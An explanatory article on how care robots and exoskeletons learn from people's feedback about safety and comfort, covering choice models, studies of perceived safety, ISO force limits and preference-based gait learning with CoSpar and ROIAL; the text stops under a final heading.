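# How robots learn from people's feedback on safety and comfort during interaction

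## How a robot learns from the person it is working with

Robots that touch, carry, guide or work beside people can keep learning from a person's reactions as they work together. Follow-up feedback is any signal that a person gives after the robot has begun to act and that the robot uses to change what it does next. Examples include a complaint, a shove, a preference for one way of walking over another, a press of the stop button and a quickening pulse. Some of these signals concern physical safety, while others concern how safe or how comfortable the person feels, and designers easily confuse them.

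Suppose a robot arm is washing a person in bed. To wipe the far upper arm, it has to reach across the body, and part of it comes to rest on the person's belly. The person says that their stomach hurts a bit. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that handles such remarks in a loop of behaviour, reaction, interpretation and update. The behaviour is the arm's current motion and the force it puts on each part of the body, and the reaction is the person's remark. The system interprets the remark as a body part and one of four requests (a large or small decrease, or a large or small increase), in this case a small decrease for the abdomen. In the update, the robot adjusts its force limit for the abdomen, pulls the arm back to a safe position, and uses a simulated copy of the scene to try different priorities among its aims, which are to keep to the washing path, spare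 the abdomen and spare the shoulder. It then resumes washing with the priorities it has learned, and the person reacts to the new behaviour.

All four requests are about force, so a complaint about anything else fits none of them. Feedback from tests of an earlier bed-bathing robot, *RABBIT* (2024), included the remark that soap and water left under the arm had caused the most discomfort. A robot that treats every complaint as "too hard" would wipe more gently and probably leave more soap behind.

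In the same tests, *RABBIT* ran at a speed and force that its designers had fixed in advance, and several participants found both appropriate, so a sensible default may suit many people without any learning. Learning during contact is useful because a default won't suit everyone, or the same person every day. Madan and colleagues point out that what people accept varies with posture, clothing and fatigue, and that what they state beforehand can differ from how the contact feels once it happens.

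### When the judge is also the person being washed

Chatbots learn from human judgements through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and engineers train the system on their answers. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, treats this as the same technique roboticists call preference-based learning. Someone comparing two paragraphs of text spends perhaps a minute and leaves any bad result to somebody else, whereas the person in the bed gets the result of their own ratings.

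A robot that learns to wash someone by trial and error needs bad trials as well as good ones, and in a bad trial the arm may press too hard on the person's stomach. Madan and colleagues add that each update can take repeated contact and several exchanges, which tires the person and prolongs the wash. They therefore run the trials in simulation, though the results are limited by how well the simulation models the person's body.

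The robot also changes while the person is judging it. When a robot bathes someone, a complaint about the third wipe is out of date by the tenth, because the robot has since changed how it behaves and the person may have relaxed or grown sore. Most robots avoid this problem by not learning while they work. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of human-shaped robots, found that engineers typically train the control software offline and then freeze it. For robots that do keep learning, the survey separates a fast loop of milliseconds to seconds, in which the robot acts with fixed software, from a slow loop of hours to months, in which the software changes. If a robot revises its priorities halfway through a bath, it has much less time than the slow loop provides for checking the revision before it touches the person again.

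### Policy, reward and utility

A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action in each situation. For the washing arm, the situation includes the angle of every joint, the position of the person and the force at each point of contact, and the action is a set of torques at the joints. Nobody could write such a rule out case by case, so engineers usually give the robot a reward, a number that scores what it does, and have a program search for the policy with the highest total reward.

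A reward function specifies the robot's objective. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) argues that designing one can be extremely hard for complex tasks. For a bed bath, the reward function would have to specify how much soreness is acceptable in exchange for cleaner skin. An engineer does not know this in advance, and it will differ from one patient to the next.

Utility is the number a model uses to represent how much a particular person likes a behaviour. It cannot be measured directly, so the robot estimates it from what the person says and does. The robot can then use the estimate as all or part of its reward.

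### Turning a choice into a number

To get from answers to utilities, the robot needs a formula that links the two. Such a formula is a choice model. Li, Tucker and colleagues (2020), in *ROIAL*, used this one to learn which gaits people liked while walking in a motorised leg exoskeleton:

P(A preferred to B) = s((f(A) − f(B)) / c)

Here f(A) and f(B) are the utilities of two behaviours, c is a positive number that is larger when the person's answers are noisier, and s is the logistic function, s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A is a gentle wipe, B is a firm one, and the person's utility for A is 0.8 higher. With c = 0.4 the fraction is 2, and s(2) is 0.88, so the person picks the gentle wipe 88% of the time. If the utilities differ by only 0.1, the fraction is 0.25 and the probability falls to 56%, which is close to chance.

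The robot has to work backwards from the person's answers to the utilities. Suppose it starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the person prefers the gentle wipe by 0.8, or prefers the firm one by 0.8. One answer of "gentle" raises the probability of the first hypothesis to 88%, and a second raises it to 98%. If the gap is only 0.1 either way, the robot needs eight answers of "gentle" in a row to reach 88%, and even a person who does slightly prefer the gentle wipe would give eight in a row only about once in a hundred tries. Learning a slight preference therefore takes many trials on the person's skin, but getting it wrong does little harm because the person barely minds.

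The formula uses only the difference between the two utilities, so two painful wipes give the same percentages as two pleasant ones if the gap is the same. This is a serious limitation for learning about comfort, because comparisons alone can't tell the robot whether either wipe was acceptable. The percentages also depend on the noise c, which Li and colleagues fixed in advance because estimating it during learning can take heavy computation. If the true noise in the first example were 0.8 instead of 0.4, the person would pick the gentle wipe 73% of the time, and a robot that assumed 88% would draw conclusions too quickly.

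The same idea applies beyond comparisons. Jeon and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed reading many kinds of behaviour as choices, including ones that don't look like choices. Praise, for example, is read as a choice of what the robot did over what the person had expected it to do. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats a correction as a choice of the altered motion over the original, and *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) treats the off switch as a choice between stopping the robot and letting it continue.

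The scheme requires someone to decide which options the person was choosing between. With an off switch, it treats not pressing the switch as a choice to let the robot continue, and therefore as mild approval. That interpretation is reasonable for an alert adult with a thumb on the switch, but wrong for a patient who has dozed off or can't reach it.

### What each signal offers and what it costs

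| Signal | What the robot can learn from it | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison ("the second was better") | Which of two behaviours the person would rather have; at most one bit of information | Going through both, and remembering the first |
| Label ("bad", "neutral", "good") | Roughly how good one behaviour was; up to two bits with four categories | Holding the scale steady across every trial so far |
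| Spoken request ("less on my stomach") | What to change, in which direction, sometimes by how much | Finding words in the middle of the contact |
| Push | Where the person wants the robot to go at that moment | Strength and reach, which a patient may lack |
| Stop | Continuing was worse than halting; nothing about what would have been better | An interrupted task, often after the discomfort has already happened |
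| Unintended signal (gaze, pulse) | Something in the person has changed, with no stated cause | Little effort, but often sensors on the body and less control over what the robot picks up |

The bit counts are upper limits, and a noisy answer carries less information. Li and colleagues expected labels to be noisier than comparisons because a consistent label requires the person to recall all their past experience with the robot, while a comparison involves only the last two trials. They built this assumption into their simulated users, so the test is not evidence for it.

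Of the kinds of feedback in the table, speech seems the most useful for the effort it takes, as long as the person can use ordinary words. Madan and colleagues had 11 young adults without mobility limitations try two ways of correcting a robot that was pressing on them: describing how it felt or naming a change of force in newtons. Ten preferred to describe it. The robot then has to work out how much to change the force when someone says "a bit". In a user study in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a robot wiped each participant's forearm with a dry washcloth, and participants adjusted the force by talking. Each request interrupted the wiping while a language model, GPT-4.1, determined the change.

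### Something to maximise, a limit, or evidence about the right action

Once a robot has interpreted a signal, its designers still have to decide how that signal should affect what the robot learns. Depending on their choice, the same complaint can lead to quite different behaviour.

A robot can treat a person's complaint about firm wiping as information about the utility it is trying to maximise. The complaint then lowers the estimated utility of firm wiping, but the robot still weighs this against its other goals. Suppose scrubbing harder adds 1.0 for cleaner skin and subtracts 0.7 for soreness. A robot that maximises the total will scrub harder despite the person's objection, because the net gain is 0.3.

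If the robot instead treats a complaint as a limit, the complaint lowers the highest force it may use on that part of the body, and it may not exceed that force even to get the person cleaner. This is the safer way to interpret pain, but it is imprecise. A limit that is too low leaves the person unwashed, and if someone pressed stop because the phone rang, the robot may learn to avoid a good motion. Bıyık describes earlier systems of both kinds, some that gave the robot a negative reward whenever a person intervened and others that treated the motion before the intervention as a violated constraint. He objects that both often treat every intervention alike and lose what the person was trying to achieve.

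The remaining option is to treat the signal as direct evidence about the right action. If the person says "no" as the arm swings left, the robot learns that left was the wrong action in that position, without first working out what the person values. This is quick, and it suits a person who can see what the robot should do. What the robot learns transfers less well, because moving left may not be wrong at a different bed.

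### A slider and two keys

Koay and his colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire built an early tool for recording people's comfort while a robot moved about. In the summer of 2004, 28 volunteers each spent about 50 minutes in a mock living room with a human-sized robot and a small hand-held box. The box had a slider with a happy face at one end and a sad face at the other, and it radioed the slider's position to a computer about ten times a second. Koay, Walters and Dautenhahn report in *Methodological Issues Using a Comfort Level Device in Human-Robot Interactions* that interference from the cameras corrupted the data, most volunteers forgot the slider after the first task, and one registered "discomfort" by opening a pen while holding the box. The researchers analysed the seven people who had used the slider most consistently. Two of them signalled discomfort when the robot passed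 behind them but showed no sign of it on video. In *Empirical results from using a comfort level device in human-robot interaction studies*, Koay, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2006) measured how much discomfort observers miss. Across seven people, the slider marked 58 moments of discomfort. Two researchers coding the video both spotted 31% of them, and at least one spotted 64%. If the slider was right, both researchers missed the remaining 36%. The robot did not learn from the readings, although the first paper suggested that a future robot could use them live to adapt its behaviour.

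The learning method comes from *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), and *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009) describes it more fully. A person watches a program act and presses one key for approval or another for disapproval. The program learns to predict how much approval each action would earn in each situation, and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up future approval, as ordinary reinforcement learning does with reward, because Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered long-term effects. When the trainer presses nothing, the program learns nothing rather than counting silence as approval, since the trainer may have looked away. The method also allows for the delay before people press a key. In one task, where the program acted roughly every 150 milliseconds, it spread each press over the actions taken between 0.2 and 0.6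 seconds earlier, about three in all. Nine people trained programs to play Tetris, and the programs cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game. Most other learning methods had barely started to improve by then, though some later reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Knox and Stone also suspected that trainers raise their standards as the program improves, so the same action earns less approval later, but they did not test this. Everything took place in simulation, where a bad move could not hurt the trainers, and the experimenters had told them to aim for the highest score, so their feedback rated performance rather than safety or comfort.

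## Physical safety, perceived safety, comfort and preference

A person lying under a robot arm may be judging at least four things at once, and a single press of a disapproval key could be a response to any of them.

Physical safety is the absence of injury or dangerous contact. An observer can measure it by force, speed, distance or harm done. Perceived safety is how safe the person feels near the robot, whatever the real danger. Comfort is how pleasant or unpleasant the interaction feels, in body or mind. Preference is which of two or more behaviours the person would rather have, all things considered. With a robot that bathes people, for example, preference can also depend on how long the bath takes and how clean it leaves them.

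Researchers often blur these concepts. The survey *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* (2021) lists comfort, trust, stress, fear and anxiety among the terms researchers use for related ideas. *A Taxonomy of Factors Influencing Perceived Safety in Human–Robot Interaction* (Akalin, Kiselev and colleagues, 2023) reports that some authors treat comfort and perceived safety as synonyms. It also quotes the definition behind the Godspeed questionnaire, a set of rating scales for robots, which combines the danger a user perceives with "the user's level of comfort during the interaction". A person who felt uncomfortable but not in danger can therefore give a low score for perceived safety.

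### How engineers measure physical safety

Engineers usually check physical safety against limits. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, list ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots, among the protocols that govern it. The 2025 edition includes material first published separately as ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people without a fence. In one of its methods, speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows as a person comes near and stops before they can touch. In another, power and force limiting, the robot may touch the person, but each region of the body has limits on force and pressure, which are lower for the face than for the thigh. These limits are based largely on measurements of when people felt pressure begin to hurt.

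A force ceiling also implies a speed ceiling. Treat the body as a spring of stiffness k, and let m be the effective mass in the collision. The energy of the motion, ½mv², goes into squeezing the spring, which takes F²/2k, so the highest speed that keeps the force at or below F is

v = F / √(mk)

With a force ceiling of 100 newtons, an effective mass of 4 kilograms and a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, the arm may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. If a complaint halves the ceiling, the maximum approach speed also halves.

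ISO wrote these limits for industrial robots, so the designer of a bathing robot has to apply them outside their intended use. A robot can also meet the limits and still cause harm. In the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning and Human-Robot Interaction*, Linard separates normative safety, which means following standards and good practice, from objective safety, which is the record of what happened in real use. A robot that has washed a dozen volunteers has little of that record, so claims about its physical safety rest mostly on the limits.

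### Questionnaires and choices

Perceived safety and comfort are subjective, so researchers have to measure them indirectly. *Perceived Safety in Physical Human Robot Interaction* describes four ways to do this: questionnaires, physiological measurements, observation of behaviour, and input devices such as the Hertfordshire slider. Researchers don't need a scale to measure preference, because they can ask the person to choose between options.

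*Do you feel safe with your robot?* (Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi, 2021) measured both perceived safety and comfort. Twenty-seven young adults played a quiz with Pepper, a talking robot 120 centimetres tall, and filled in questionnaires after each of five rounds. For perceived safety, they rated themselves and the robot on eight five-point scales between opposites, such as anxious and relaxed, or threatening and safe. For comfort, they rated six statements, for example that interacting with the robot was uneasy, annoying or confusing.

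Across the rounds, perceived safety correlated with comfort (0.78), the sense of control (0.72) and trust (0.67). The questionnaires overlap, which weakens these figures as evidence that the notions are related. One of the eight safety scales runs from uncomfortable to comfortable, another from lacking control to being in control, and a third from unreliable to reliable. Some of the correlation would appear even if feeling safe had nothing to do with feeling comfortable.

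In one round the robot belittled the players whether they answered correctly or not, responding to a correct answer with remarks such as "This was an easy one". Comfort fell clearly, from 5.02 to 3.99 on a seven-point scale. Perceived safety fell from 3.70 to 3.34 out of 5, but this drop was not statistically significant. With 27 people, the test could easily have missed a real drop, so the result is only weak evidence that an insult can reduce comfort while leaving perceived safety largely unchanged.

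### What the law requires about stress

European machinery law already covers more than injury. The 2006 Machinery Directive, which still applies, requires manufacturers to keep the operator's discomfort, fatigue and psychological stress as low as possible under the intended conditions of use. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces it in January 2027, keeps that duty and also requires manufacturers to address both the risk of contact and the psychological stress the interaction may cause when people share a space with a machine or work directly with it. Where relevant, a machine whose behaviour develops through learning must also respond to people appropriately and communicate what it is about to do in a way they can understand.

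Neither text sets a threshold for stress or prescribes a questionnaire, so manufacturers have no numerical limit for stress comparable to a limit on force. The duty concerning discomfort and stress also applies to the operator, whom the directive defines as someone who installs, operates, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. A patient being washed by a robot does not clearly fit this definition. A European Parliament report quoted by Akalin and colleagues has broader wording and would let people use robots "without risk or fear of physical or psychological harm", but it is not binding law.

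### What makes people feel safe

*Perceived safety in human–cobot interaction for fixed-path and real-time motion planning algorithms* (Tusseyeva, Oleinikov and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that perceived safety can change while the physical protection stays the same. In the study, 48 people experienced four ways of planning the motion of a cobot, a robot arm built to work alongside people. All four protected them by speed and separation monitoring. In some the arm followed a fixed path, and in others it continually replanned its route to get more work done. People felt safer with the fixed path, at least when the arm was not also adjusting its speed to their heart rate. Slowing the arm according to heart rate reduced productivity and did not make people feel safer.

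Predictability probably explains the result for the fixed path, since a person soon learns where the arm will go next. But surprising behaviour does not always reduce perceived safety much. In another round of the quiz, Pepper announced an error, shut down for 30 seconds, then drove up to about 0.6 metres from the player with an alarm sounding and opened and closed its hands. Perceived safety was 3.54, only slightly below the 3.70 of the ordinary round. Akalin and colleagues suggest that the players saw this as a brief glitch that did not affect the game, and they warn against assuming the same where odd behaviour disrupts the task.

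Two other kinds of behaviour lowered perceived safety far more. When Pepper stood close and demanded an answer every second and a half, perceived safety fell to 2.97 and the sense of control roughly halved. When it stopped hearing the players and marked correct answers wrong, perceived safety fell to 2.90, the lowest of all. The hearing fault posed no physical danger, but a designer who took the score as a warning of such danger might slow the robot down or move it further away instead of giving it the better microphone it needed.

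Distance and speed do matter, though people differ in how much. Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, tried to capture the difference with a single personal number, ρ, in an index that runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). For a robot approaching a person, the index is

[(d − v²/2A − D_min) / (D_max − D_min)]^ρ

with any result outside the range cut off at 0 or 1. Here d is the distance to the person, v the closing speed and A the robot's strongest braking, so v²/2A is the distance it needs to stop. D_min is the closest acceptable distance, for example 0.46 metres, and D_max is a distance that counts as fully safe, for example 3.7 metres. Suppose a robot 1.5 metres away approaches at 0.75 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 0.28 metres to stop, and the fraction in the brackets comes to 0.23. For someone with a ρ of 0.29 the index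 is 0.66, and for someone with a ρ of 2.87 it is about 0.02. Both values of ρ come from the study, in which 0.29 was the average for one group and 2.87 the highest in the other.

The study simulated a medical evacuation in which a wheeled robot carried 31 of the 61 participants along part of an 11-metre route, and the other 30 stood by as it passed. Pandey and colleagues fitted ρ afterwards from the participants' ratings and the sensor data, so the robot did not adapt to anyone during the trials. They interpret the lower ρ of the people the robot carried as a sign that those people felt safer. However, the bystanders rated their general safety higher, averaging 5.46 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.23 for the people the robot carried.

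The ratings and the index also conflict on the effect of repetition. People's ratings of safety rose from 3.58 to 4.11 out of 5 on a second ride, but the paper concludes that they felt less safe because their index fell from 0.88 to 0.83. The ratings deserve more weight because people reported them directly, while the index is a formula fitted to them. The ratings are also consistent with Tusseyeva and colleagues, who found that people felt safer as they got used to the arm during the experiment, while earlier experience with robots made no difference.

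Temperament and task also affect how safe people feel. In the quiz study, people who scored higher on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious and tense, felt less safe (a correlation of −0.56). Akalin and colleagues report that viewers of an earlier set of videos said they would feel safer with a robot that looked for a lost object than with one that reminded them about important medication. Most of the people in the evacuation and quiz studies were students, and how safe a frail person feels in a robot's grip may depend on factors that these experiments did not test.

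### Five hard cases

The table shows how the four notions come apart. The cases are invented, and the answers describe one plausible person in each.

| Case | Physically safe? | Feels safe? | Comfortable? | Would the person choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slow, soft arm frightens someone it cannot injure | Yes | No | No | No |
| A firm grip hurts but prevents a fall | Yes, compared with falling | Yes | No | Yes |
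| An exoskeleton gait feels pleasant but strains the knee | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An arm presses too hard on a leg without sensation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, as far as they can tell |
| A fast lift gets someone to the toilet in time | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Any two columns differ in at least one row. Physical safety differs from perceived safety for the frightening arm, and comfort differs from the other three for the firm grip. Preference differs from physical safety for the pleasant gait and from perceived safety for the fast lift. Experiments also find that comfort ratings and preferences behave differently, so the distinction between them is more than a matter of wording.

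A robot that could not injure a person by contact can still contribute to an injury by frightening them, because a frightened person may jerk away and fall out of a chair. In *Influence of robot motion and human factors on users' perceived safety*, Nertinger, Kirschner and colleagues (2023) describe a scheme that scales the robot's speed to its distance from the person, based on when people startle.

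Suppose a robot catches a stumbling person, who says "ow". If the robot treats this as a limit on its grip, it will hold more gently the next time the person stumbles, perhaps too gently to stop the fall. Asked a minute later, the same person might well choose the painful grip, so a robot that learns only from the first reaction learns about comfort but not preference.

Even a considered choice between gaits can be misleading. Cartilage has no nerves, so a knee joint can wear for a long time before it hurts, and someone who compares two gaits over a few minutes can judge only how they felt during that time. The choice may not reflect a real preference, since the person might choose differently if they knew about the wear, but the robot receives the choice they make without knowing.

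A leg without sensation is the most worrying case for a robot that learns from complaints. Nerve damage from diabetes or a spinal injury can leave a person unable to feel pressure that is damaging their skin. The washing robot of Madan and colleagues would receive no complaint about this pressure, and a robot that counts silence as approval would become more confident with every bath that the pressure is acceptable.

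### From "users are comfortable" to "the robot is safe"

Developers may be tempted to offer good comfort ratings as evidence that a robot is safe. The inference needs four premises:

1. If the behaviour were dangerous, the people experiencing it would sense the danger.
2. People who sense a danger report it as discomfort.
3. Their report concerns the behaviour that the robot will go on to perform.
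4. The behaviour puts nobody else at risk.

If all four hold, a dangerous behaviour would have produced a complaint, so no complaints means no danger. False alarms, like those of the quiz players who felt unsafe with a robot that misheard them, do not weaken this argument. It fails only when people miss a real danger.

People often miss dangers. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023), in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, point out that current robot learning relies on people for its training signals and assumes that they understand the dangers. That assumption fails in the cases of the numb leg and the worn knee. It also fails in long tasks, where, as Kim and colleagues describe, an early mistake can stay hidden until the robot touches something much later. For example, a patient can find a robot's handling pleasant until it starts to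 lift them, even though it has misjudged where their weight lies.

People also do not always report the dangers they sense. A patient may keep quiet out of politeness, or because the alternative is a long wait for a nurse. Others forget, as most of the Hertfordshire volunteers did. Linard warns that survey answers do not always match what people do, and Gu and colleagues note that safe learning methods often neglect the possibility that someone gives an incorrect safety signal. A questionnaire at the end of a session makes forgetting less likely, but it does not make a patient who is afraid of seeming ungrateful more likely to speak up.

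If a robot keeps learning, even an honest and perceptive report on its behaviour soon goes out of date, because the behaviour changes. Average ratings may also not apply to people unlike those who gave them. If thirty students report that they were comfortable with how a robot handled them, that is little evidence of how the same force would affect an eighty-year-old with thin skin.

The requirement that nobody else is at risk fails whenever the robot works around other people. For example, a patient may feel fine while a nurse has a hand under the patient's shoulder, where the arm is about to come down. In the evacuation study, people on the robot and people beside it rated the same trips differently, so asking only the passenger would have missed half of those involved. Asking everyone is also difficult because, as Gu and colleagues observe, people with different values may want different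 things from the robot.

The inference from comfort to safety is therefore weakest for frail patients with poor sensation, who are among the people care robots are meant to serve. Comfort reports can still be evidence about safety. A force limit does not account for a recent operation, a bruise under a sleeve or a long-standing shoulder problem, and the patient's complaint may be the first sign of any of them. Akalin and colleagues call physical safety necessary but not sufficient, and give the example of a robot with a sharp tool that moves very fast near a worker. Even if the robot can always prevent injury, the worker would be under constant stress, which no force sensor would register.

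Robots can act on comfort reports more safely within a range that engineers have checked by other means, with a maximum force and, where the task needs one, a minimum. A cautious designer might let complaints tighten the robot's limits and never let contentment loosen them, but if a robot's hand is holding someone up and its grip gets gentler after every complaint, it will eventually let the person fall.

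## Learning which behaviour is comfortable from comparisons and labels

Powered exoskeletons suit this kind of arrangement because engineers can prepare a set of gaits in advance and let the wearer choose among them. Atalante, a leg exoskeleton that Wandercraft makes for people with paralysed legs, has 12 powered joints and walks without crutches. For each combination of settings, such as step length and step duration, a program searches for joint motions that stay stable each time a foot hits the floor, and engineers store the results in a gait library. The program often picks the stable motion that uses the least mechanical energy. Researchers don't yet understand well how this relates to what wearers like, and a stable gait can still feel awful to the wearer.

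Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, let wearers search the library by comparing gaits. Their program, CoSpar, treats comfort as a utility to maximise and infers it from the wearer's preferences. They describe the work as the first use of preference-based learning to optimise dynamic walking without crutches. Thatte and colleagues had published a preference-based method for leg devices in 2018, so the work was not the first for leg devices in general.

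### What the model learns from one comparison

CoSpar stores what it has learned in a Gaussian process, a model that gives every setting an estimated utility and an uncertainty. The model assumes that similar settings have similar utilities, so an answer about one gait also changes the estimates for its neighbours. In the first experiment the setting was step length. Before any answers, the correlation between the utilities of two step lengths a distance d apart was

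exp(−d² / 2l²)

where l is the length scale, which Tucker and colleagues set at 3 centimetres. Step lengths 1 centimetre apart then have a correlation of 0.95, and step lengths 6 centimetres apart have a correlation of only 0.14.

Suppose a wearer walks with steps of 10 centimetres, then with steps of 16, and reports that the second gait felt better. In units rescaled for this example, every step length starts with an estimated utility of 0 and an uncertainty of 1 (a standard deviation). Let g be the utility of the 16-centimetre gait minus that of the 10-centimetre gait. A larger g makes the wearer's answer more probable, but very large gaps were improbable to begin with. The program finds the value that best balances the two by maximising

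ln Φ(g / 0.4) − g² / (2 × 1.73)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which CoSpar uses in place of the logistic function in the choice model described earlier. The 0.4 represents the noise in the wearer's answers, and 1.73 is the variance of g before the answer. The maximum is at g = 0.6. The program then fits a bell curve around that value, with a standard deviation of 0.7, down from 1.3 before the answer. It also updates the utilities of all the other step lengths according to how strongly each correlates with g.

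| Step length | Estimated utility | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | −0.30 | 0.83 |
| 13 cm | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 cm | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| 16 cm | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 18 cm | 0.27 | 0.87 |

The wearer has never tried 18 centimetres, but it now looks almost as good as 16 because it is close to the preferred length and far from the rejected one. The estimate for 13 centimetres has not changed, since that length is equally close to both. The uncertainty about the two gaits the wearer tried has fallen only from 1 to 0.83, because the answer gave information only about the difference between them.

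### Choosing the next gait

To choose the wearer's next gait, CoSpar uses Thompson sampling: it draws a random utility curve from the model, one that fits the answers so far, and offers the gait at the top of that curve. If the program always offered the gait with the highest estimate, it could settle on 16 centimetres after one answer and never discover that 18 was better. After the single comparison above, 16 centimetres beats 10 in about 80% of draws, so the program may still offer the shorter step again. As answers accumulate, the draws become more alike, and the program mostly offers gaits that the wearer is likely to enjoy.

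After each trial, the wearer compared the gait only with the one immediately before it, because Tucker and colleagues had found that people struggle to remember more than two trials at once. The wearer could also suggest a longer or shorter step, by 10% or 20% of the range. CoSpar records this as a preference for the suggested gait over the one just tried, even though the wearer has not yet walked with the suggested gait.

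Suggestions improved learning in every simulated setting. This was almost guaranteed, because the simulated user based each suggestion on the slope of the true utility function, so the suggestions nearly always pointed towards something better. Real people can be wrong about gaits they haven't tried. Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022), whose *POLAR* toolbox brings together CoSpar and two later methods, give the example of a wearer who asks for a faster gait and then finds faster gaits uncomfortable. They recommend that the model treat suggestions as noisier than comparisons, and labels as noisier still.

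Three able-bodied people tested CoSpar in Atalante over 20 trials each, with 15 possible step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. After about five trials, the program had narrowed the search to a fairly small range, and the three people preferred similar but not identical lengths. Each person then walked with the gaits that the model rated highest, average and lowest, in random order, and ranked them without knowing which was which. All three rankings matched the model's, which had a 1 in 216 probability of happening by chance. Because the gaits came from the top, middle and bottom of the model's scale, the test shows that the program could tell good gaits from bad ones, but not whether it had found the best one. One of the three people repeated the procedure with two settings at a time, first step length and duration, then step length and width, and the rankings again matched the model's.

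The wearers also breathed into a mask that measured their energy use. These measurements gave no information about their preferences, because Atalante moves the legs and the wearer does not have to work to walk.

Each added setting multiplies the number of combinations to search. Six settings with ten values each give a million combinations, and updating a Gaussian process over all of them between walks takes too long. A follow-up method, LineCoSpar, updates the model along only one line through the space of settings at a time and favours lines through regions that already look good. This works when the aim is to find one good gait, but it leaves most of the space unexplored.

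### Labels and a region to avoid

Li and colleagues wanted to know how much a wearer likes each gait across the whole range, including the mediocre ones, because such a map could help explain why people prefer some gaits to others. Their method, ROIAL, asks for a label after every gait and, if the wearer is willing, a comparison with the previous one. The wearer chooses one of four labels:

- Very bad: the gait feels so unsafe or uncomfortable that the wearer never wants to repeat it.
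- Bad: the wearer dislikes the gait but does not feel unsafe or uncomfortable.
- Neutral: the wearer neither likes nor dislikes it and would try it again.
- Good: the wearer likes it and would keep walking with it for a long time.

In the model, three thresholds b₁, b₂ and b₃ cut the utility scale into these four categories. A gait with a utility below b₁ is very bad, one between b₁ and b₂ is bad, and so on. Because people label inconsistently, the model gives each label a probability:

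P(label y) = s((b_y − f) / c) − s((b_{y−1} − f) / c)

As before, s is the logistic function and f is the utility of the gait, but c is now the noise in the labels. The threshold below the lowest category is minus infinity, and the threshold above the highest is plus infinity. Suppose the other thresholds are 0, 1 and 2, the noise is 0.5, and a gait has a utility of 0.2. The wearer then labels it very bad with a probability of 40%, bad with 43%, neutral with 14% and good with 3%.

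Labels show whether a gait was acceptable at all, which comparisons don't. Li and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance, so the cutoff for an acceptable gait depends partly on their guess about when a wearer would call a gait "very bad".

ROIAL tries to avoid gaits in the lowest category and map only the rest. In each round it picks 500 gaits at random, estimates their utilities and discards those likely to be very bad. It then chooses the remaining gait whose label and comparison should reveal the most about the wearer's utilities.

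A question is most informative when the model cannot yet predict the answer but the wearer can give it confidently. In the earlier example of the gentle and firm wipes, an answer carries about 0.47 bits of information if the person prefers one of them by 0.8, but only about 0.01 bits if the gap is 0.1 and the person is close to guessing. ROIAL avoids questions that the wearer could only guess at, which also spares the wearer from choosing between two gaits that feel the same.

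### How much risk of a bad gait to accept

To decide which gaits to discard, ROIAL uses a single rule. It admits a gait if

mean + λ × standard deviation > b₁

where the mean and standard deviation come from the model and λ is a number that the engineer chooses. Suppose a gait has a mean of −0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the lowest threshold is 0. With λ at 0.5 the left side is 0.05, and the program admits the gait. With λ at −0.45 it is −0.425, and the program excludes it.

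A positive λ is optimistic, since it makes uncertain gaits easier to admit, and a negative λ is cautious. The rule can also be read as a minimum chance of being acceptable. The model estimates that the gait in the example has a 34% chance of lying above the threshold. A λ of 0.5 would admit it, because the minimum is then 31%, but a λ of −0.45 would reject it, because the minimum rises to 67%. In the test with people, Li and colleagues used +0.45, which sets the minimum at 33%. The program could therefore offer someone a gait that, by its own estimate, had a nearly 67% chance of being very bad.

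They accept this because they consider an occasional bad gait tolerable. Safe-exploration methods, used on quadrotor drones among other machines, treat an unsafe action as a catastrophe and try only what is very probably safe. These methods need a starting point already known to be safe. If every gait begins with a mean of 0 and the threshold is also 0, a negative λ excludes every gait and learning cannot begin. A cautious program can also keep excluding a good gait because it never gathers evidence that the gait is good. An optimistic program corrects itself, since a label of "very bad" lowers the estimates for that gait and its neighbours, and the program stops offering them.

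The simulations somewhat weaken the case for optimism. Li and colleagues ran ROIAL on 50 artificial utility functions with several values of λ. The program tried fewer very bad gaits when λ was lower. Within the acceptable region, the cautious setting of −0.45 predicted comparisons about as well as an unrestricted version and labels slightly better.

Optimism seems defensible when something other than the wearer's labels prevents injury, each bad trial is short, and the wearer can feel that the gait is bad and stop it. A healthy volunteer in a laboratory, walking with gaits that engineers have checked for stability, comes close to meeting all these conditions. Many of the people Atalante was built for do not, because paralysis often comes with the loss of feeling described earlier and their leg bones have often become fragile from disuse. For them, the limits on pressure and joint load have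 to come from measurement. An optimistic λ could still be reasonable inside those limits, where the worst outcome is a minute of unpleasant walking.

The definition of the lowest label makes the problem worse. A wearer may choose "very bad" because a gait feels unsafe, uncomfortable, or both, and the label does not show the model which.

### What three wearers' labels revealed

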